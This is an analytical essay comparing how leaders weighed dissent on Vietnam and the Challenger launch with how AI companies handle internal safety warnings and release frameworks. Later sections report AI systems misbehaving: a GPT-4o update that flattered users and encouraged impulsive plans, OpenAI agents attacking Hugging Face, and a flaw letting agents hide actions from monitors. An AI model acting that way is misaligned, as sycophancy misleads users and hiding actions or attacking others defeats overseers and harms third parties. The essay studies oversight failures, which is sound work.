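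Dissenters also restrained themselves. Thomson described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials stay silent on one issue to keep their influence for the next. They avoid resigning for the same reason, and an American official who resigns has no seat in a legislature from which to continue the argument. Thomson took pride in being his superior's "favorite dove". In 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title.

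Thomson was guessing at what Ball felt, and he admitted that matters might have worsened faster without Ball, so the war's continued growth does not prove that Ball had no influence. Thomson also saw the reactions of Ball's colleagues as a smaller obstacle than exhaustion and the pride of officials whose reputations depended on having been right.

Hirschman used Thomson's article to argue that an official doubter loses power because everyone knows in advance what he will say. Ball's objection was therefore weak evidence against any particular plan, just as a flag is weak evidence when it comes from a safety team that flags almost every model. A president could discount Ball's advice for this reason without disliking him.

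An adviser who opposes the same policy ten times may be repeating a single judgment, and he may be right. To find out whether Ball objected to everything, the president would have had to look at his advice on other subjects. The president could also have examined Ball's reasons, which were less predictable than his conclusion. Anyone could compare Ball's forecast of 300,000 troops with the number in Vietnam.

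Consistency can make a minority more persuasive. In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux asked groups of six people to name the colours of 36 blue slides. When two members secretly working for the experimenters called every slide green, the others also answered "green" 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the two called only 24 slides green. The effect was small, and no one's career was at stake. Moscovici argued that people who never waver seem certain, which makes others wonder whether they have seen something real. Ball's colleagues could more easily attribute his persistence to the role they had asked him to play.

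### The recommendation not to launch Challenger

On 27 January 1986, high winds made NASA postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger until the next morning. Forecasters expected it to be about 26°F (−3°C) at the new launch time. This alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the sections of each booster.

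The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, took testimony from the people involved. That evening the engineers explained their concern to NASA managers in a conference call:

1. Cold makes an O-ring harder, so it takes longer to close the gap when the rocket ignites. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.
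2. If the first ring seals too slowly, hot gas can get past it. A second ring was there as a backup, but after a fraction of a second the joint might have moved too far for it to seal.
3. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left jet-black soot.
4. Nobody knew how the rings would behave at lower temperatures, so NASA should not launch unless they were at 53°F or above.

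The NASA managers had serious objections. Gas had also passed an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more soot, but he could not quantify the danger. He had been trying to get test data on cold O-rings since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the engineers were proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He worried that the limit might delay launches until April.

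A comparison of all 24 flights would have strengthened the engineers' case. Investigators later found ring damage on all three launches below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. The discussion that night focused on flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

### How the burden of proof moved

NASA normally expected contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly, but that night Thiokol's engineers felt they had to show it was not. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days later.

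When evidence is poor, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. Suppose the data made a 10 per cent chance of disaster plausible. A manager would have to wait if the rule were to prove the launch safe, but could go ahead if the rule were to prove it dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the cold would make every seal fail, because five seals held that day.

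The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same reversal in NASA's second fatal shuttle accident. In 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", although only the pictures could have shown whether there was one. The discouraged engineers later dropped a slide about the need for better pictures from their presentation.

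### Who reversed the recommendation

Thiokol's own managers reversed the advice against launching Challenger. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the company's objection. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, then asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted half an hour.

Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they thought nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers for their votes.

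When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers who still objected later testified that the managers' authority had intimidated them, that they were used to leaving decisions to managers, and that they lacked the figures to argue further. Boisjoly said he had already done all he could. These explanations fit Morrison and Milliken's account of people who stay silent because speaking seems dangerous or pointless.

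Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him, while Lund recalled wondering what he had missed.

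### Misconduct or routine

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to the rest of the shuttle programme. The officials with final authority over the launch never learned of the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

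The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules. But she told Times Higher Education that, after reading the testimony, she decided the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". She added in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used.

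Vaughan's explanation centres on the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept departures from how a design should perform. NASA's engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When damage first appeared, they studied it, decided the joint could tolerate it and continued flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more ordinary. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that this could continue because budgets and schedules favoured flying while a problem seemed minor, and because senior officials relied on the engineers closest to the joint to tell them how serious it was.

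The two accounts are closer than this contrast suggests, since the Presidential Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk. The main difference is that the commission blamed individual managers more, while Vaughan thinks replacing them would have left the causes in place. The Columbia investigators largely agreed with her, but she worked on their staff, so their agreement is not fully independent.

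Vaughan's account better explains why Mulloy did not mention the dispute when he spoke later that night to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Mulloy thought that the call had settled a matter for his own level of management, and that no launch rule had been broken. Established routine explains the call itself less well. The Columbia investigators noted that NASA had never before reconsidered such a risk on the eve of a launch, and both Lund and Boisjoly thought it unusual to have to prove that a launch was dangerous. Pressure from an important customer, which the commission emphasised, helps to explain why Thiokol's managers gave way.

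### Whether NASA distrusted the engineers

Some social scientists attribute the launch to *groupthink*, a group's tendency to value agreement over criticism. According to Astronomy's summary of this view, NASA's staff stereotyped the contractor's engineers as outsiders. If so, NASA may have discounted the engineers' warning because it saw them as outsiders.

NASA's managers disputed Thiokol's reasoning, but Hardy refused to launch Challenger over the company's objection, which is strong evidence that they did not dismiss its advice out of distrust. The managers also had little reason to suspect the engineers' motives. Thiokol risked annoying NASA, a major customer, by asking for a delay, so its advice went against its own interest and deserved extra weight.

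NASA's managers also received opposite recommendations from Kilminster on the same night. They challenged the evidence when he said he could not recommend a launch, but when he returned with a recommendation to launch, they asked if anyone disagreed and requested a signed copy. The flight data had not changed. They had reason to question the first recommendation more closely, because it contradicted years of approvals, but his reversal should have prompted questions too. The difference suggests that the conclusion mattered more to them than its source.

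At Thiokol, rank mattered more than distrust. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people's positions affected how much weight they and others gave their information. Mason could leave Boisjoly out of the decision without thinking him biased or incompetent. The Challenger launch is therefore a poor example of a decision-maker discounting a distrusted faction. It is better explained by the engineers' unwelcome conclusion, years of accepting damage, and managers' authority over engineers.

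## Safety and product factions in AI companies, and who decides

The largest AI companies employ some people whose main job is to judge how dangerous a model is. A chief executive can more easily see them as a separate camp than engineers like Morton Thiokol's, who were warning about boosters they had helped to build. The clearest evidence of such camps comes from OpenAI, where arguments about safety contributed to the founding of a rival company, the brief removal of the chief executive and a long series of resignations.

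### Quarrels over trust at OpenAI

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI and helped build its early language models. He cared about the conditions under which AI was built and did not oppose building it. According to Tech Brew's summary of notes he kept at the time, which The New Yorker obtained for an April 2026 investigation, Amodei wanted OpenAI's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause. If another company came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, OpenAI would stop competing and give that company its resources. The clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. He and several colleagues later left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

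In this dispute, a specialist distrusted the decision-maker. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", meaning Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Distrust of Altman also led to his dismissal. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed him and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had compiled memos about him, one of which listed "lying" first among his alleged habits. Directors also accused Altman of deceiving them about safety procedures. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to resign, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

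The events fit poorly with the story many people remember, in which a product faction defeated a safety faction. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that Altman's removal put in doubt, so their support for him is weak evidence of their views on safety. In 2024 a law firm that had reviewed the affair concluded that it arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. According to Tech Brew, the firm did not produce a written report of its investigation, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

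Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is better evidence of two factions. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike had struggled to get the computing power the team needed. TechYes quotes his public statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

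Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August. He thought those who left were "sort of individually giving up", much as Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers. His figures are a critic's estimate, but the balance inside OpenAI was also shifting in other ways, as it had recently hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer.

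Safety staff continued to leave in 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned publicly in the same week of February. By mid-August, OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

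These departures are weaker evidence of a feud than Leike's statement, because people in other jobs were also leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI that year, including a former operating chief. A resignation from a safety post is evidence of factions only if the person left over a dispute about safety.

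### People who share the fear but disagree about building

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on making models more powerful rather than on a safety team. He specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge from huge amounts of data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees' shares vest after six. He gave up money by not waiting another two months, which is evidence that he believed his forecast but not that the forecast is correct.

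Coxon had also worked at OpenAI. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that many people there had not really absorbed the risk to civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and so believed they had to win the race themselves. If Coxon is right, a safety team at Anthropic could fail to stop a model even if every executive believed its assessment of the danger, because they would accept the risk in order to win the race.

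Coxon added that senior people expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Outsiders cannot verify those conversations, but some people at the companies have said similar things openly. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), and Amodei and Altman have called for slower development.

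Dividing people into "safety" and "product" misclassifies many of those involved. Amodei and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether to keep building. Sutskever and Altman fell out over honesty. Leike wanted a larger share of the company's resources, as department heads often do. A chief executive could share a safety team's fears and still see the team as a rival when it asks for a delay.

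### What Altman and Musk have said about the safety camp

Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of the "traditional AI-safety stuff", in Tech Brew's version of the quotation. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* takes the remark as his explanation for why so many safety researchers left.

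The remark suggests that Altman sees a safety camp and places himself outside it. But he could dislike a group's outlook without thinking its aims are hostile, and the remark doesn't show how he treats its test results. The New Yorker also asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, the prevention of disasters such as human extinction. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This is weak evidence of the leaders' views, because the representative may not know what every researcher does.

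Elon Musk objects to having separate safety teams. In early 2026, after the safety team at his company xAI had left, he said that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. He has a point, because a company can keep a safety team for show and ignore its advice. Engineers who are responsible for safety can also fix a fault without first persuading another department.

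The weakness of Musk's arrangement is that no particular person has to write an assessment. If nobody writes one, the chief executive has none to consider or discount, and an investigator may never learn whether anyone saw the danger.

Former employees say xAI neglected safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and reports that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Both claims come from anonymous sources. In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

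Yet Musk does not dismiss warnings about AI. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes his September 2026 response to employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who call their models very dangerous: "I think we should believe them". He had little to lose by believing them, because those companies are his competitors.

### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI has published a detailed account of how safety assessments reach its decision-makers, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI most closely tracks the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development.

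1. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. They have decided in advance which scores suggest that it may have reached a dangerous level of capability. They can add slower studies, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached the dangerous level or asks for more research.
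3. If the model has reached that level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It explains how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The framework's description of these reports does not specify which team writes them. In the 2023 version, OpenAI gave that task to its Preparedness team, which sent the group regular reports with recommendations.

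The group's recommendation also reflects more than the danger. Under the framework, the group should make its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and should consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. Leaders could therefore count the disruption from a delay twice. Suppose the group would like to delay a model by eight weeks but recommends four to limit the disruption. An executive who assumes the four weeks reflect only the danger might then cut them to two because of the launch schedule.

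OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. But the company makes "a holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the rule takes effect only after people agree that the danger is serious enough.

The same document requires OpenAI to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This record would help an investigator tell whether decision-makers believed a warning and accepted the risk, or didn't believe the warning.

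Employees who disagree have some recourse. Anyone at OpenAI can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework or a problem with its implementation. These options are more useful to an analyst who thinks leaders skipped a step than to one who thinks they followed every step and reached the wrong answer.

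### Advice, sign-off and veto

The Safety Advisory Group gives *advice*, so OpenAI's leaders can release a model against its recommendation. A *required sign-off* holds a release until a particular person or body approves it. A *veto* lets a release go ahead unless someone intervenes. Both can stop a launch, but if the person who holds the power is busy, badly informed or afraid to act, a model that needs a sign-off stays unreleased, while one subject only to a veto goes out.

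OpenAI's board committee has something close to a veto. In 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But company leaders brief the committee on the tests, so its members may hear about a dispute only from the people whose decision they are reviewing. According to TRPlane, under the 2023 framework the advisory group's recommendations were to go to the board and the leadership at the same time.

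Formal authority may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within a week. Tech Brew reports that his allies have since filled the board, which may make directors less willing to overrule him.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in 2025, required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a model's release after reviewing reports on its capabilities and safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with a trust that appoints some of the company's directors. The officer, Jared Kaplan, could therefore stop a release, but he was not independent of the business because he was a co-founder with a large stake in it.

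Under that policy, Anthropic's staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. They could take complaints about the officer himself to the board, and the company promised to protect people who made reports. This channel would have been little use to Coxon, because he objected to the race between AI companies, which the policy allowed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

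Google DeepMind and Meta published their own frameworks in February 2025. At Google DeepMind, internal councils had to approve the plan for dealing with a model that reached a warning level. At Meta, reviewers assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

| Who reviews the danger | Power | Effect of an objection |
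|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Leaders can overrule it |
| OpenAI's board committee | Close to a veto | The committee and board can delay the release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | Required sign-off | The release waits |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Required sign-off on a safety plan | The plan waits |
| Meta's reviewers (2025) | Advice | Leaders can overrule them |

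A chief executive who distrusts an adviser can ignore the advice unless she needs the adviser's signature. Then she has to provide better evidence, wait, or find someone more agreeable. A required sign-off therefore makes an assessment harder to discount, but it also gives her a reason to politicise it, just as the leaders Rovner describes pressed analysts whose support they needed.

### The break-up of the Preparedness team

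In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change and that Saachi Jain became interim head. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence".

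At the end of that month, according to an August report in the Financial Times, OpenAI also broke up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead the team, moved to studying self-improving AI. The company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

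OpenAI denied disbanding the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both accounts describe specialists divided by subject and differ mainly on whether they still form a team. The arrangement was not entirely new, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

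Critics fear that the company has lost an independent voice. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of its products. The Next Web points out that no single team now assesses all the risks together, so two specialists might each accept a risk when the combination would look unacceptable. There may also be fewer senior people to object. In May the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed both a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems, but OpenAI's August statement mentioned only Jain.

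The case for the change is that specialists are more useful when they work beside the engineers. The Next Web notes that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved their experts in the same way. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* considered a similar argument in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research division. Engineers may also trust a colleague's warning more than a rival department's, just as the chief executive postponed her launch when warned by an engineer she had known for ten years.

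Both views predict fewer formal warnings. Suppose four of OpenAI's next 20 models develop a serious fault. A separate team would have caught three of them at the final review, but after the reorganisation the review receives only one warning. If the specialists helped engineers fix two faults earlier, OpenAI releases only one faulty model. If they noticed those two faults but kept quiet to avoid a quarrel with their managers, it releases three. Both cases produce one formal warning, so to tell them apart an investigator would have to look for early repairs and for faults that appear after release.

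Critics and supporters could also both be partly right. Suppose a separate team sends ten warnings and leaders act on four, while embedded specialists send five and leaders act on three. The new arrangement raises the share of warnings that leaders act on from 40 to 60 per cent, but reduces the number from four to three.

Events so far fit either view. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the break-up, so having a separate team had not prevented a serious failure. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so someone could still delay or stop a model after the break-up. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not say who made the August decision. It may have come from specialists in their new posts, from work the old team had already done, or from executives alarmed by the attack.

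## Whether AI companies have discounted their own safety assessments

Outsiders know what happened to only a few of the safety warnings that staff and advisers have given the leaders of AI companies. OpenAI's leaders set several of these warnings aside, according to employees or the company itself. In other cases, OpenAI or Anthropic delayed or withdrew a model. A leader who rejects a warning may distrust the people who gave it, dislike its conclusion, face a deadline, accept the risk or have been given a weak argument, so outsiders cannot infer her reason from the rejection alone.

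### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike's Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In the same announcement, the company admitted that it had no way to steer an AI system more intelligent than people or prevent it from "going rogue".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that the company's quarterly budget gave the team far less, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's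 questions.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, it would have owed the team 20, or 5 a year if split evenly over four years. But one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate its share, and that the company might have meant to provide most of it in the fourth year. In that case, OpenAI could have supplied 1 unit in the first year and still kept its word. It closed the team after ten months.

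Kahn's sources said the requests were refused but did not say what reason, if any, the leaders gave. Chips were scarce, and every research team wanted more. The leaders may also have thought the research was less useful than the researchers did. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and "empirical understanding". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Leaders with that view could have refused the chips even if they believed in the danger.

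Distrust may have played a part after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Five sources told Kahn that the shortage then got worse. The research had not become less valuable that month, so a sudden cut would suggest that leaders held the dispute against the team. But Sutskever also stopped working at the company, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, though it could still have worsened later.

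Several people gave Kahn the same account, but the team had only about 25 members when it closed, so these sources may have been repeating one another. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. A record of every team's requests and refusals before and after November 2023 would be better evidence. Without one, competition for scarce chips is the simplest explanation, though hostility to Sutskever's team could plausibly have contributed.

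### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how it overruled some of its testers. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts and encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

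OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that experienced model designers talk to each new model at length before release, in what staff call "vibe checks". Some of them thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because of the users' reaction. It later described this as "the wrong call", without naming who made it.

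The designers' warning was vague, but the users' approval was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose one update in ten has a serious personality fault, and designers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Their unease should raise the estimated chance of a fault from 10 to 25 per cent. If users like only 30 per cent of faulty updates and 90 per cent of sound ones, their approval brings the estimate back to 10 per cent. But people tend to like flattery. If the fault is flattery and users like 90 per cent of flattering updates too, their approval isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

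The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than "vibe checks", its testers' impressions of the model, though he noted that this was only one of several problems the company described. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on such impressions, even when the user trials look good.

Distrust explains this decision poorly, because OpenAI relied on the designers for their judgment and had no evident quarrel with them. A better explanation is that the warning was weak and the company put too much faith in user trials. The company may also have preferred the evidence that favoured a launch. Updates that the designers liked and users disliked could test this. If OpenAI launched those as well, it was choosing whichever evidence supported a release.

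OpenAI's leaders had one earlier sign of trouble. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reported that in March 2025 Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails concerned an earlier version of the model, so they were not evidence that the April update was worse, but they gave the leaders a reason to ask whether users' enthusiasm was always a good result.

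OpenAI's account is somewhat more credible because it embarrassed the company. But OpenAI chose what to include, and the designers' original notes are not public, so readers cannot tell whether "slightly off" is a fair summary of those notes.

### Advisers who opposed adult content

In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

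The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's own advisers had objected to its plan for an erotic mode. OpenAI had chosen a council of specialists to advise it on users' wellbeing, and briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the council unanimously opposed it. Members argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around any age check. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

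The age check was also unreliable. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* gives its error rate as 12 per cent, which may be the share of minors the system took for adults.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the feature would produce smut rather than pornography, and it would not generate explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Those limits reduce some dangers but do not address the advisers' concern about dependency, which can develop through text alone.

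The advisers did not persuade OpenAI to abandon the plan, but they may have helped delay it. The company had intended to launch the feature at the start of 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then postponed it indefinitely while insisting that it was still coming. The faulty age check could have caused the delay even if every adviser had approved.

OpenAI had acted on advice from the same council before. Its members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed distressed, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. This suggests that OpenAI did not distrust the council in general. But the advice on parental controls helped the company do something it already wanted to do, while the advice on adult content was to give up something its chief executive had announced.

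The advisers' unwelcome conclusion therefore explains Altman's decision better than distrust of them does. He may also have agreed with their forecast of harm but accepted the risk, since he argued that adults should be free to choose. The published accounts do not show whether he thought the forecast was wrong.

### Employees who asked for more monitoring

The best-documented case of a company putting a deadline ahead of a warning comes from the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*) that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

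The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed, according to DT Next. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They thought managers dismissed each question or acted on it too slowly.

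Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This does not establish who answered the emails. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

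The journalists saw the emails, which makes this evidence stronger than recollections alone. They did not publish the emails in full, so readers cannot judge how specific the warning was. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives the newspaper an interest in the company's reputation, but the spokesperson did not dispute that the emails existed.

Later findings support the employees' concern. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI models, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Neither finding proves that the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

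In the exchange as reported, the executives talked about the schedule and did not dispute the danger or question the employees' motives. They may have believed the warning and accepted the risk to meet the deadline, or they may have thought the danger too small to discuss. They may also have used the deadline as a polite excuse for dismissing the warning. To test whether it was an excuse, an investigator could check if the same executives let other problems delay the tests, such as a fault that would have made the model less useful.

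The delay the executives avoided may have been small compared with the later ones. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and then paused its most advanced training for 11 days in September, a total of 25 days. If better monitoring would have taken two days to set up, it would have saved time on average if it had more than an 8 per cent chance of making both pauses unnecessary, even ignoring the harm to other organisations. The executives could not have known these figures, but the comparison shows that a deadline alone is a poor reason to reject a quick precaution.

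### How OpenAI answered outside researchers

OpenAI was more hostile to the security company Hacktron, whose researchers said in July 2026 that they had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, told the Times, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

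Stuckey's remark was about the researchers' conduct, not the flaw they had found, and it is the clearest sign of irritation with a source in any of the cases. But the researchers had broken into his company's systems, so he had reason to be annoyed apart from any rivalry. They could also demonstrate the flaw, so OpenAI did not need to trust them to know it was real, whereas the employees who asked for monitoring could only warn that something might go wrong.

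In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report sat in OpenAI's programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug. Sending the same report by a different route is close to the comparison needed to show that its source affected how OpenAI treated it. But an overloaded inbox explains the delay as well as distrust does, because the staff who first received the report may not have read it carefully.

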